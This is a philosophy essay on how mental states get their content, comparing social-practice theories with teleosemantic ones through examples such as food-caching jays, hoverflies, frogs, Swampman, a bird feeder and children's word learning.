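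A defender of social practice might answer that content and practice depend on each other, as the stones of an arch do. Mutual dependence is not a problem in itself, but builders need a wooden frame to hold up the first stones until the arch can support itself. Similarly, an infant needs something to support her until she can take part in the practice, and so did the first people who ever made claims. Whatever supports them has to work in creatures without language, so each proposal about what it is implies something about the jay.

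### Directedness without content

Hutto and Satne reject the fourth step. They agree that beliefs and desires get their content from social practice, but they think a creature can be directed at something without representing it. As Danón explains their view, the creature only has to respond selectively to things of some kind because of the history of its species. A frog's snapping is directed at flies because catching flies fed its ancestors. A frog that snaps at something that merely looks like a fly misses its target, but it makes no false judgement because it has not taken anything to be a fly.

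On this account, the jay that dug up the bead failed to get food but did not believe anything false. The infant starts out in a similar condition. She responds to the people and things around her, and she acquires states with content as she becomes involved in those people's practices.

Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, defend the same view against two objections. Some critics say that it puts a break between creatures with content and creatures without it, although evolution is continuous. Hutto and Myin reply that small evolutionary steps can lead to a new kind of mental state, which seems reasonable, since small changes to forelimbs also led to flight. They also argue that neither the information an organism carries nor its evolved functions can amount to a standard of truth, and other critics ask why customs should do any better. Hutto and Myin answer that they can draw on more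 sciences than their rivals, including anthropology and developmental psychology. This answer is weaker, because although anthropologists can describe how a child comes to speak as her elders do, a fuller description would not explain how the elders' habits set a standard that all of them could fail to meet.

It is also hard to describe how a creature gets from targeted responses to a practice without assuming that it can already think. The psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that human thinking grew out of cooperation between two individuals who pursue a goal together, each knowing that the other is doing so. He thinks this cooperation came before language and group-wide standards. Satne objects that knowing what a partner knows is a demanding kind of thought. To represent that two people see one thing differently, a creature seems to need to represent the thing they both see. If so, Tomasello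 has presupposed the content he set out to explain.

Satne suggests a simpler beginning, in which children tend to conform, can coordinate with others, and are sensitive to approval and disapproval. A child can be sensitive to a frown without thinking about the adult's opinion of her. Satne thinks this approach can also explain how two-month-old babies interact with adults, without assuming that the babies draw inferences about other minds. Her proposal makes it easier to see how a child could join an existing practice. It is less clear how the first practice acquired its standards, because conformity alone produces only the uniform habits of Haugeland's hominids, who could not all be wrong.

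### Non-conceptual attitudes

Brandom explains the content of claims by what speakers are committed and entitled to, and he explains these commitments and entitlements by how speakers treat one another. When Ben takes a star away from Ana, he treats her as no longer entitled to her claim. If treating her this way meant judging that she is not entitled to it, Brandom's account would be circular, because it would explain one contentful thought by another.

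Laurier suggests that Ben's attitude has non-conceptual content. A state has such content if it presents things as being a certain way, even though the creature may lack the concepts needed to describe them that way. Ben can then treat Ana's claim as out of order without the concept of entitlement. This avoids the circle as long as some creatures can have non-conceptual content without any concepts. Laurier thinks anyone who attributes non-conceptual content to animals and infants will accept that condition.

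Laurier's proposal attributes more to the jay than Hutto and Satne do, because it allows the bird's state to be false. He points out that a creature might be in an incorrect state without being able to recognise it. He thinks admitting this possibility also helps make sense of the idea that speakers can be wrong without anyone noticing.

Brandom would still say that the jay has its content only because speakers interpret it. Laurier argues that this is consistent with using non-conceptual content to explain concepts, since the jay needs no concepts of its own as long as someone else has them. That may be consistent by definition, but before the first speakers had concepts, nobody could have interpreted anyone else's attitudes. On Brandom's view, those attitudes would therefore have had no content with which to start a practice.

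Laurier doubts that non-conceptual content has to be derivative. Brandom's account requires creatures who treat some acts as wrong before they have any concepts, like the people who beat anyone entering the hut without a leaf. If they can do that, Laurier does not see why only creatures with concepts could treat something as having content. Giving up the claim that non-conceptual content is derivative would remove the difficulty about the first speakers, but it could create another problem for Brandom. Laurier warns that if someone explained non-conceptual content without mentioning norms, the content of claims would also turn out to rest on something other than norms.

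### Ginsborg's child and the parrot

Ginsborg's idea of going on, which she thinks comes before any grasp of rules, could also apply to an infant who has not yet joined the practice. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, describes a child who has learned to count by twos from listening to other people, as children learn to count by ones. After the child reaches 40 and says "42", someone asks whether she should have said "43". She can't explain her answer, and she might not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", but she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg takes this at face value, holding that the child thinks 42 fits what she has said so far, and thinks so without applying a rule.

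Ginsborg compares children with a parrot that learns to say "green" when it sees something green. Even if everything its trainer showed it was green, opaque and inedible, the parrot will still say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup or a green apple. The bird's inborn way of generalising settles this, because the training examples also fit a narrower class. A child sorting green spoons from blue ones also depends on her training and her inborn way of generalising, and Ginsborg thinks that these fully explain which box she puts each spoon in. Unlike the parrot, the child also takes the green spoon to belong with the other green things.

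This gives Ginsborg a reply to Kripke's sceptic, who assumes that the speaker can be confident about "125" only if she first establishes that she meant addition. On Ginsborg's view, the speaker can say that 125 is the appropriate answer given her earlier answers, whatever she meant by them. To mean addition is then to be disposed to give the sum while taking it to be appropriate in this primitive sense.

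But the child takes 42 to be appropriate because her natural dispositions lead her to say it, and Wittgenstein's pupil presumably finds 1004 just as appropriate. Ginsborg points out that none of us would hesitate to tell a child that 42 comes next. This shows that we share the child's confidence, but not that it is correct. So Ginsborg seems more successful at describing an attitude that could come before language than at showing what makes one continuation right.

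Her account could apply to an animal if the animal had this sense of appropriateness. The parrot's training gives no reason to think the parrot has it. The child showed hers by being puzzled and insisting on her answer when someone challenged it. An observer of jays would therefore have to look at what a bird does after someone interferes with its digging, not just at where it digs.

### Pettit's three developments

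Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, imagines creatures who are like human beings except that they do not yet follow rules, and asks how they would start to. He models this on David Lewis's account of convention, which starts with creatures who have no conventions and must decide which side of the road to take when they meet. They settle on whatever has worked before, and the resulting regularity functions as a convention.

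Pettit expects three developments. First, the creatures become sensitive to things of some kind, as even a simple animal can under conditioning. Second, because they act together for shared goals, they become aware of that kind as something they have in common. Third, because they teach and learn from one another, they can recognise that if two of them sort things differently, at least one must be wrong. For instance, if they have all come to prefer ripe fruit and they gather it together, they have to attend to ripe fruit in general, not just to the piece each is holding. When a teacher puts a fruit in the basket and her pupil throws it out, they can look again to see which of them was wrong.

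In Pettit's sense, following a rule requires more than reliably getting things right. An air conditioner keeps a room within certain temperatures despite changes in the weather, but it doesn't try to. People usually follow rules out of habit, but they stay in control because they are ready to step in when something seems wrong. Someone who bites into what she took for a tomato and finds it tastes like a pepper will stop and look at it.

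In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, Pettit distinguishes the ability to follow a rule from a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mistakes. Suppose a man takes a fight for a game. We say he has wrongly judged it to be a game, but we could instead say he has correctly judged it to be a game-or-a-fight. Something has to make the first description the right one. Pettit observes that this problem arises for "any simple animal or robot" to which we ascribe representations, whereas following a rule also requires the creature to be guided by a wish to get things right.

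The jay and its bead raise Fodor's problem, so Pettit's three developments were not meant to settle whether the bird's belief is about food. Pettit uses social practice to explain less than Brandom does. In his account, it explains how creatures come to be guided by standards, and some other theory has to explain the contents of simpler states.

Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's account may be circular, presupposing the rule-following it is meant to explain, and Pettit presents his 2023 essay partly as a response. Acting together for a shared goal seems to require intentions, which have content. Pettit can take that content for granted when he is explaining rule-following, but someone trying to explain all content in the same way could not.

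### Evidence from food-storing birds

Hutto and Satne's view credits animals with the least, and some critics think it credits them with too little to explain what they do. *Behaviourism Redux* compares directedness without content to behaviourism, and objects that psychologists have already tried this approach and found that it fails. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, calls for an account of states that have content but fall short of beliefs and desires. Danón develops the objection in the most detail.

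Danón argues that if a creature responded to an object without representing it in any particular way, it should respond the same way each time, unless something prevented it, such as a broken leg or an approaching predator. But woodpecker finches, which use twigs and cactus spines to get larvae out of holes, do not treat every twig alike. If a twig is too long or has side shoots, they shorten it or break the shoots off first. She concludes that the finch represents the twig as too long, or as something close to that.

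Someone who denies this could say that the finch responds to bundles of properties, with one bundle triggering poking and another trimming. Danón replies that twigs differ in many ways from one occasion to the next, and that we cannot tell from this explanation which differences the finch will ignore. If the bird represents a twig and its size, we can predict that it would also strip off plastic leaves attached by an experimenter. This prediction is worth testing, but a bundle of properties that included width would yield the same prediction, so success would not be strong evidence for content.

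Her best case is an experiment by Nicola Clayton and her colleagues on scrub jays, birds that store food and come back for it. The jays hid crickets in one side of a sand-filled tray and peanuts in the other. The experimenters let them search after one day on some trials, when the crickets were still fresh, and after four days on others, when the crickets had decayed. Jays normally prefer crickets to peanuts.

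| Time since hiding the food | State of the crickets | Where the jays searched first, trials 1 and 2 | Where they searched first, from trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Fresh | Cricket side (most birds) | Cricket side (most birds) |
| Four days | Decayed | Cricket side (most birds) | Peanut side (all birds) |

Clayton and her colleague Anthony Dickinson describe the birds as remembering what they stored, where and when. Danón argues that nothing the jays could perceive in the tray explains the change. The tray looked much the same after four days as after one, but the birds' experience of rotten crickets had changed. To search as they did, they had to combine several facts about the same hidden food, including which side it was on, how long it had been there and how long that sort of food lasts. Danón does not give the number of birds, so "all" may mean only a few.

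The jays might instead have smelled the decayed crickets through the sand and learned to avoid the smell. Experimenters can rule this out by removing the food and replacing the sand before the birds search. Or the jays might have learned to go to the peanut side whenever a long time had passed since they hid the food, without representing anything as rotten. But if the crickets are on the left in one tray and on the right in another, no single rule about left and right will work, so the bird has to keep some record of where it put the crickets and consult that record later.

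According to Danón, Hutto and Myin can accept that an animal uses an internal stand-in for an absent object, and they deny only that the stand-in must have content. For it to have content, they say, its correctness conditions must help to explain the animal's behaviour. Danón accepts this test and thinks that the jays pass it. They at first expected four-day-old crickets to be fresh, but corrected this mistake after digging some up. She contrasts them with ants, which, according to Knoll and Rey (2017), can't correct their route back to the nest after someone has moved them. The ant's internal state may not match its location, but the mismatch doesn't affect what the ant does next.

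Danón may be overestimating what the jays' correction shows. An animal that simply did less of whatever had just disappointed it would also change its behavior after digging up rotten crickets. The jays were more selective, since they stopped searching for crickets four days after caching them but still searched for them after one day. But an animal could learn to do that by associating each interval with what it found, without registering that it had been in error. It is harder to deny that the jay's record of where the crickets are can be incorrect. If an experimenter swapped the crickets and the peanuts overnight, we would expect the jay to go first to the side where it had put the crickets, and we would have to explain this by where its record placed them, not by where they were. Refusing to call the record incorrect then seems to be mainly a decision about how to use the word.

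So the experiment gives fairly good reason to think that jays have states that can be mistaken, but it does not determine what those states are about. The jays searched after one day or after four, so they would have made the same choices whether they expected crickets to go bad on the second day or the third. The group who thought that the jay by the post was looking for small nut-scented objects could also say that these birds expected cricket-scented objects on the left and no longer hoped to eat them.

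Evidence that animals draw conclusions would show more, because an animal that reasons has to connect one state with another. Suppose a jay knows that there is a nut under one of two cups, and then sees that the left cup is empty. If it goes to the right cup, it may have concluded that the nut must be there, but it may merely be avoiding the empty cup. A test with four cups, in two pairs, can distinguish these explanations. The experimenter hides one nut in each pair and shows the bird that one cup is empty. A bird that merely avoids that cup will choose among the other three, and so will pick the empty cup's partner about one time in three. A bird that reasons by exclusion will pick the partner nearly every time, because it is the only cup certain to hold a nut. Even this result would be weaker evidence of reasoning if the bird had done the test often enough to learn that the cup beside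 an empty one holds a nut.

Danón proposes that birds have an intermediate kind of content, different from that of speakers, which represents particular things as having certain properties but lacks the structure of a sentence. Defenders of social practice could accept this and still hold that practices are necessary for the contents peculiar to human beings. They would have to give up the claim that all content comes from social practice, and with it the first step of the circularity objection. An infant could then use these simpler contents to join the practice.

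### Norms among animals

A defender of social practice could also accommodate animals by supposing that they have practices of their own, which would give their states content without any help from people or language. Wittgenstein's example of imaginary chimpanzees that taught and corrected one another suggests that this idea makes sense. Researchers disagree about whether any real animals have such practices. Danón lists Kristin Andrews among those who think that apes have a basic, implicit understanding of social norms, and Hannes Rakoczy among the sceptics.

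*Naïve normativity* proposes that social animals in general may be able to reason about how others should act. It extends Ginsborg's primitive normativity, so an animal would need the relevant experience, a motive to go on in the right way and some sense that the right way is appropriate, but not language or the ability to think about its own thoughts. *Animal Normativity* (2019) compares an account of this kind with a more demanding one, which requires an animal to have thoughts about how things should be or how it should act. Because those thoughts already have content, norms of the second kind could not be the original source of the animal's content. The first account is more useful to someone who wants norms to come before content, if an animal can have a sense of appropriateness without contentful thought.

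Both need to find behaviour that shows a norm and not just a conflict of interests. Clark's nutcrackers, which store pine seeds, sometimes hide them in areas that many birds share. They do this secretively, and a bird may sit in a tree looking down for several minutes before it dives to the ground to hide its seeds. This makes sense if other birds might steal them, but it does not suggest that nutcrackers regard stealing as wrong. Even if a nutcracker caught a thief and chased it away, a sceptic could say that the owner was angry or was protecting its food, and that the thief learned to avoid angry birds.

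The evidence would be stronger if birds that had lost nothing joined in the chase, and if the flock afterwards kept the thief away from places where other birds could still feed. That would resemble the people who bar an intruder from their next festival, because the penalty would change what the thief could do within the group. A sceptic might still say that the birds were attacking a bird they had learned to associate with trouble. But she asks too much if she demands behaviour that fits only one norm, since Ben's treatment of Ana does not meet that standard either. A fairer requirement is that the norm explain the behaviour better than fear, anger and habit do.

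Some followers of Wittgenstein would deny that a solitary animal can meet any standard. On their view, a bird that digs in the wrong place fails to get what it needs but has done nothing incorrect, because correctness requires a practice in which others could correct it. This seems true of the kind of correctness that involves being answerable to someone, since no one can hold a jay to its belief about the crickets. But a belief also counts as incorrect when things are not as it represents them, even if no one is in a position to object.

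Even if some animals hold one another to norms, many others seem to have none and still behave flexibly, as Danón points out. A practice among jays would also apply only to what the birds did in front of one another. It might settle which acts counted as stealing, or which calls were false alarms. But the jay that buried a nut by the post did so alone, and no other jay checked whether it was right to go back there.

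## Function as a source of content that needs no ascriber

Hearts are for pumping blood, so if the solitary jay's heart stops pumping properly, something has gone wrong, whether or not anyone notices. Perhaps a state of the jay's brain is also for something, such as guiding the bird back to food. The state could then fail at this, and so be mistaken, even though nobody holds the bird to a standard. Teleosemantic theories, which explain content in this way, are the main rivals of the social account. If one of them is right, infants can have states with content before they join any practice, and the circle described earlier does not arise.

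Brandom concedes part of this to his rivals. In *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality* (2001), he notes that a soldier ought to march north-west if his sergeant has ordered him to. But orders, like promises and intentions, already have content, so they cannot explain how anything comes to have content in the first place. Appealing to the function of hearts avoids this circularity, because nobody had to intend hearts to pump.

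### What a part is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping is its proper function, a term the philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Karen Neander's definition, which is roughly that a part's proper function is to do what earlier parts of its type did that helped the creature's ancestors to leave descendants, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, and the noise was a by-product.

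Brandom explains the difference with a device that sorts marbles by size. If all the small marbles happen to be red, the marbles that fall through are both small and red, but the device selects them for being small. A small blue marble would also fall through, and a large red one would not.

A part can have a proper function that it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because that is what such glands did for the creature's ancestors. A list of the gland's present dispositions would omit this function, just as a list of a speaker's dispositions omitted the difference between what she would say and what she should say. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues that definitions of function that ignore history cannot deal adequately with parts like this. The function of a sperm's tail is to get the sperm to an egg, but hardly any sperm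 reach one. Failure is therefore the usual outcome, which counts against the reply by some of her opponents that a malfunctioning part is just a statistically unusual one.

### The hoverfly's rule

Kripke's sceptic asked what fact makes it true that a speaker is following one rule rather than another. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looks for that fact in the history of the species. Her first example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot for much of the day and darts after passing females. It reacts so readily that it also chases pebbles and distant birds.

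Instead of turning to follow the female, he turns away and accelerates in a straight line to intercept her. The biologists Collett and Land found that his turn fits a formula:

turn = angle of the image − (speed of the image ÷ 10) ± 180

The angle is how far the target's image lies from the centre of his retina, in degrees, and the speed is how fast it crosses the retina, in degrees per second. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns 130 degrees in the opposite direction. This works because females cruise at about 8 metres per second and are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about 0.7 metres. He also follows the formula when the target is a dried pea.

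The fly probably doesn't calculate any of this. Millikan says that he has an unexpressed purpose to conform to the formula, meaning he inherited a mechanism that spread through the species partly because it made males turn in this way. A blind male has the same purpose, although he has no disposition to turn correctly. If the wind happens to blow a male onto the right heading, his movement matches the rule but he has not exercised any competence.

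The sceptic can now propose a "quoverfly" rule. Suppose that no male hoverfly has ever seen a female whose image crossed his retina in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The quoverfly rule tells males to do nothing in that range and otherwise follow the formula, so it fits every past successful pursuit. Millikan replies that the exception never helped a male catch a female. Similarly, someone in a red, fur-lined coat is warm because of the fur, and mentioning the colour does not improve the explanation. Even if every male had a blind spot for that range, so that the quoverfly rule described their dispositions exactly, following that rule would not be the function of their mechanism.

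She also distinguishes the formula, which concerns an image on the retina, from the rule "If you see a female, catch it", which the fly follows by following the formula.

| Rule | How well healthy males match it | Did matching it help to explain why their ancestors bred? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by the formula | Very well | Yes |
| Turn by the formula, but do nothing in one range of speeds | Just as well, if that range never comes up | No, because the exception played no part |
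| If you see a female, catch it | Often badly | Yes |
| Chase anything whose image is about half a degree wide | Very well | No, because only chases after females led to offspring |

A male that chases a pebble conforms to the formula but does not achieve the purpose of conforming to it, so his chase counts as a failure rather than a success at chasing small things.

Millikan replies to the sceptic by asking which rules explain past success, instead of which rules fit past behaviour. Many rules fit the behaviour, but far fewer explain the success. She admits that this assumes the exception really is an extra complication, and so relies on distinguishing natural from gerrymandered properties, as Lewis's proposal did. A determined sceptic could reject that assumption, but he would then be doubting explanation in general, not just facts about what a creature means or is trying to do.

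### From flies to "plus"

Nobody inherits a rule for using the word "plus", so Millikan needs to explain how a creature can have purposes that its ancestors lacked. She uses the example of rats, which inherit a mechanism that makes them avoid the taste of whatever they ate soon before falling ill. They have this mechanism because it benefited their ancestors. A rat that falls ill after eating soap therefore acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before, and even if the soap was harmless and an infection made the rat ill.

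Millikan thinks human intentions are purposes of the same general kind. People can state their intentions to themselves, but they also have to be guided by those statements in one way and not another. If this required a further stated intention, there would be a regress, so at some point they must have an unstated purpose. She argues that this purpose is biological, because otherwise belief, desire and inference would be an accidental by-product of systems that evolved to do something else, and she asks what else that could be. So what someone means by "plus" depends on inherited ways of learning and on training in arithmetic.

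Millikan's view also implies that saying something false differs from departing from what other people say. In jackstraws, a player tries to lift one straw without moving the others, and whether he succeeds does not depend on whether anyone agrees that he did. A honeybee dances at 10 degrees from the vertical to send other bees 10 degrees to one side of the sun. If there is no nectar in that direction, the dance is wrong, even if every bee in the hive follows it. The community view had trouble accounting for mistakes that everyone makes.

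But the argument is much less detailed for "plus" than for hoverflies, because Millikan leaves it to psychologists to say what the inherited rules are and how arithmetic lessons produce someone who adds. Suppose the capacity for learning spread because it led children to pick up their elders' skills. Then a pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 has failed to do what that capacity is for, provided his teacher was adding two and not doing something that only resembled it. The teacher was once a pupil too, so this explanation needs a further fact about what the teachers were doing.

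Pelland (2019), in *Grounding Normativity in Biology*, tries to supply such a source. Intentions to add develop out of intentions to count, which draw on two inborn systems that humans have before they can speak. One estimates how many things there are, less precisely as the number grows, and the other keeps track of up to four objects at a time. Nobody chooses to follow the rules of these systems. Pelland argues that the sceptic cannot reinterpret them, because a quus-like description would add a clause that explains nothing about how the systems helped creatures survive.

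This is a good reason to deny that the number systems have bizarre functions, but it does not show that they determine addition. A system that cannot tell 125 things from 126 would serve its owner equally well whether she added or used a function that gave one more than the sum for every total above a hundred. She learns to be exact by learning from other people how to count. Pelland says that the details of this step are unsettled, and allows that social convention may still cement the meaning of a sign such as "+". For arithmetic, then, it seems likely that inherited systems make some ways of going on natural and other people's corrections narrow these down.

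### What the frog's state is about

The jay does not add, so its case might be easier. Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The visual state that triggers the tongue could be about a fly, about food, or about a small, dark, moving thing. Which snaps are mistakes depends on which of these the state is about. For example, snapping at a small, dark pellet moving past is a mistake if the state is about a fly, but not if it is about a small, dark, moving thing.

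| What the frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small, edible beetle | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet rolling past | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, if the frog has brain damage | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Millikan and Neander assign different contents to the frog's visual state, and neither content is "fly". Millikan chooses "frog food" because she looks at the mechanism that uses the state to move the tongue. That mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and it did so in the past when the state coincided with the presence of food. Neander chooses "small, dark, moving thing" because she looks at the visual system that produces the state. Selection favoured a system that responded to size, darkness and movement. It could not have favoured a response to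 nutritional value, because the frog's eyes have never been sensitive to that.

The test that worked for marbles does not help to decide whether the frog's signal represents food or small, dark, moving things. Only size affected which marbles fell through, not colour, but both properties mattered for frogs. Catching small, dark, moving things would not have helped the frog's ancestors if those things had not been food, and this mechanism would not have caught their food if it had looked different.

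Paul Pietroski made up a story to show that Millikan's choice has odd results. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. They start climbing a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state is about the absence of snorf. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will run to it, and they might not recognise a snorf if they met one. Millikan accepts the result and asks how else a tortoise could see something as food, since being nutritious is not a property that can act on its eyes.

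Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer on the ground that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Neander defends her own answer by arguing that scientists who study vision need to know which visible features an animal detects before they can explain anything else it does. Both arguments are about what ascriptions of content are for. If the dispute has to be settled this way, the practice of giving reasons has a small role after all. Selection has established two relations, one between the state and food and the other between the state and a certain look, and ascribers can only choose which of these to call content.

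The two groups watching the jay disagreed in the same way. Millikan's theory supports the food group. Neander's supports the scent group about the state produced by smelling the nut. But she offers her theory only for perception, so it need not apply to what the bird remembers when it returns in the afternoon. The jay may have one state about a smell and another about food. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that no theory of this type, teleological or otherwise, picks out the fine-grained, determinate content people assume mental states have. That seems right about the frog. But a theory can leave some cases open and still exclude "food until next March and gravel afterwards", which the observers could not do from behaviour alone.

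### A creature with no history

Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby, destroying him and by coincidence turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Millikan opens *On Swampkinds* with the passage in which Davidson says that the copy cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that he does not see how its sounds could mean anything.

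Teleosemantics implies that, because Swampman has no ancestors, at first even his heart is not for pumping blood and none of his states is about anything. Many people find this hard to believe. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) describes the challenge that what a creature represents surely depends on how it is built now and not on where it came from.

Teleosemanticists usually reply that they are describing what belief is, not what people would call a belief. People could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of, but that skill did not make them experts on its nature. Similarly, they may be good at recognising beliefs in ordinary creatures and have no authority about a creature made by lightning. Millikan's version of this reply, which Richmond calls the stock argument in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, treats Swampman as a supposed example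 of a scientific kind. Richmond thinks this misses a better use of the story, as an illustration of how scientists reason, and that the standard objections do not affect that use.

The water reply defends the theory against intuition, but it does not explain why history should matter. Suppose lightning makes a copy of the jay. The copy flies to the post and digs as the original would have, and the keeper predicts this by the same method. So the difference in content between the jay and its copy does not help explain the digging. Making content relative to the jay's watchers had the same problem. A teleosemanticist can answer that function instead explains why there are birds whose brain states so regularly lead them to food, whereas the copy's brain states do so by coincidence.

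The copy might soon acquire content. Papineau lists other processes that could give a state a function, including selection among connections in a single brain. If digging feeds the copy and its brain strengthens the connections that led to the digging, its states may acquire functions within days. But he accepts that this still requires a history, only a more recent one.

An account of content can also start from goals and leave out ancestors. *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* describes a lion that crouches in the grass when a buffalo is upwind and moves differently when it is downwind. She does neither of these things when she is not hunting. On this account, she has goals because most of what she does gets her what she needs to stay alive, and her perceptions have the contents that explain how she adjusts to the buffalo's position. The copied jay could soon have goals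 and perceptions with content in the same way. However, this account makes it harder to say what a blind hoverfly is failing to do, since he may never have succeeded at it.

Someone might instead give the copy content by treating it as if evolution had shaped it. A contributor to the online discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman* points out that this abandons teleosemantics for Dennett's intentional stance. The content would then depend on interpretation again.

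### "Supposed to" without "ought"

Martin Kusch, who defended Kripke's account of communal practice, objects that biological norms are norms only in a metaphorical sense. Nobody introduced them or punishes departures from them, so they lack what he calls a norm-authority. Pelland replies that Kusch has assumed what he needed to prove. An authority would also need standards for its own rulings, and these would have to come from another authority or from something else. If they can come from something else, it is not clear why the first authority was necessary. Pelland adds that a community whose norms depend on agreement needs a fact that makes its members agree and not "quagree".

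Pelland has the stronger argument here, but Kusch is right that a function gives a creature no reason to fulfil it. One of Millikan's own cases shows this. Suppose an infection makes a rat ill after it eats corn, the only food it can get. The rat now has the purpose of avoiding corn, but it will starve if it fulfils that purpose, and it has no reason to do so. Likewise, a male hoverfly that follows the formula may dart after a bird, which then notices and eats him.

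Most teleosemanticists agree that no "ought" follows from a norm of function, by which they mean only that a part can malfunction. They do not need an "ought" if Hattiangadi is right that content requires correctness but not prescription. Reasons, however, have to count in favour of an action. The rat's need for food counts in favour of eating the corn, but the function of its aversion does not count in favour of starving. So function might settle what an animal's states are about and still leave open what it has reason to do.

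Pelland is less sure that the two kinds of norm are separate. People do not normally say that a heart follows rules, and he admits that explicit rules seem different. He suggests that all rules involve representations of how the world is supposed to behave, some inherited and others learned. That may be true, but representations have content, so a theory that uses function to explain content cannot begin with them.

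### What designers and users settle

The thermostat on the keeper's wall gets its function from its designers and users, not from selection. Brandom regards this as a reason not to explain content in general by the function of artefacts, since their designers' and users' purposes already have content. This is no objection to explaining the content of a thermostat's states by its function. Millikan would add that the designers' purposes are biological, so on her view the explanation ends in selection and learning, while on Brandom's it ends in social practice.

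A thermostat's purpose can settle whether it regulates the room's temperature or the curve of its metal strip, which feedback left open in the candle case. People bought the thermostat to keep the room warm, so it failed to serve its purpose when the room got cold.

People can also give something a function that it has never performed. If a factory makes a new kind of smoke alarm and every one is defective, the alarms are still for detecting smoke. By contrast, a mechanism in a hoverfly has a function only if it performed that function in some of the fly's ancestors. And people can change a device's function without altering the device, as the owners of Dennett's vending machine did by moving it to Panama.

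Suppose the keeper buys a feeder that is meant to open for jays and stay shut for squirrels. A spring under the perch closes a switch when the weight on it is about that of a jay. Another bird of the same weight lands there, and the feeder opens. This is an error because the feeder's makers and owner want it to feed jays. It would not be an error if she were using the feeder to find out which birds weigh as much as a jay. She therefore fixes what counts as success for the feeder through her purposes in buying it, relying on it and repairing it when it sticks. Saying that it "thought the other bird was a jay" does not fix anything further.

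The closed switch might represent that a jay is on the perch, which was false, or that something with a jay's weight is on the perch, which was true. Either would explain how the feeder normally does its job, and Millikan and Neander disagreed over the same choice in the case of the frog. The designer may have settled it by deciding that the switch should register weight and that the rest of the feeder should treat this as a sign of a jay. In that case, human purposes fix the function of the switch as well as that of the feeder.

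A designer's intentions may not be enough to give a switch content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea's theory allows a representing system to get its function from design, but also requires its internal parts to stand in relations to the surroundings that the system can exploit, for instance by carrying information about them. Labelling a wire "jay present" does not give it such a relation to jays.

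The designer may also have had no view about the switch. She might have tried one spring after another until jays got in and squirrels did not, without working out that weight made the difference. She and the keeper would still have settled what the feeder is for. To find out what the closed switch represents, if it represents anything, someone would have to examine what closes it and how the feeder uses it.

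## When correction changes the system: training and networks without language

The designer changed the feeder by trying one spring after another until it did what she wanted. Parents also change a child by correcting her, but they treat her as if she already meant something by her words. In doing so, they help to bring about the meaning they ascribe to her, which is the third sense of "fixing" content.

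### Making an ascription come true

A two-year-old points at a cow and says "dog". Her father tells her that she thinks it's a dog because it has four legs, but that dogs bark. She probably didn't think anything so definite. She may use the sound for any large animal, or to make him look. After a few months of such exchanges, she calls dogs "dog" and cows "cow", and when her grandfather teases her by calling a cow a dog, she tells him that dogs bark. Her father treated her as if she already had a word for dogs, and this helped her acquire one.

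McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that much of everyday psychology works like this. On her "regulative view", people ascribe beliefs and desires mainly to form and regulate minds, their own as well as other people's, according to shared norms about what to believe on given evidence, what to want, and what to do in the light of both. Tadeusz Zawidzki, who holds a similar view, calls the process mindshaping. McGeer contrasts her view with what she calls the standard view, on which people ascribe beliefs and desires in order to detect states that are already there and to predict what others will do.

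McGeer compares it to learning chess. A novice can memorise the rules quickly, but she needs practice and correction from other players before she can think as the game requires. After that she can often see what her opponents are trying to do, because they have learned to think in the same way. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake, rather than looking for other rules that would explain the move, and they sort out who is wrong. People treat hypocrites in much the same way. When a man's actions don't fit the beliefs he professes, others usually blame him and expect him to change, rather than simply revising their opinion of what he believes.

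People also regulate themselves. When Ana announces that she intends to leave the camp at dawn, McGeer would say that she is making up her mind rather than reporting a state she has detected in herself. After saying so, she packs her bag and sets an alarm. If she is still in her tent at noon, the remedy is to get up, not to examine herself more carefully next time.

If McGeer is right, people are good at predicting one another largely because they have made one another predictable. As evidence, she cites the difficulty autistic and non-autistic people have in understanding each other, which she says is about equal in both directions. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone who thinks people predict others by imagining themselves in the same position would also expect trouble between minds that work differently. The two accounts may also be compatible. *The complementarity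 of mindshaping and mindreading* (Peters, 2018) treats shaping minds and reading them as complementary.

According to Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Zawidzki requires mindshaping to shape minds and not merely behaviour, without depending on mindreading. The father can meet the second requirement. He heard "dog", saw a cow and objected, without needing to know what his daughter meant. His objection was about the cow, not her state of mind. *Making Folk Psychology Explicit* argues that people usually give reasons of this sort, citing facts in the world instead of beliefs and desires, as when someone says that a man bought a present because it was his wife's birthday. A child could start to respond to such reasons before she had any idea what a belief is.

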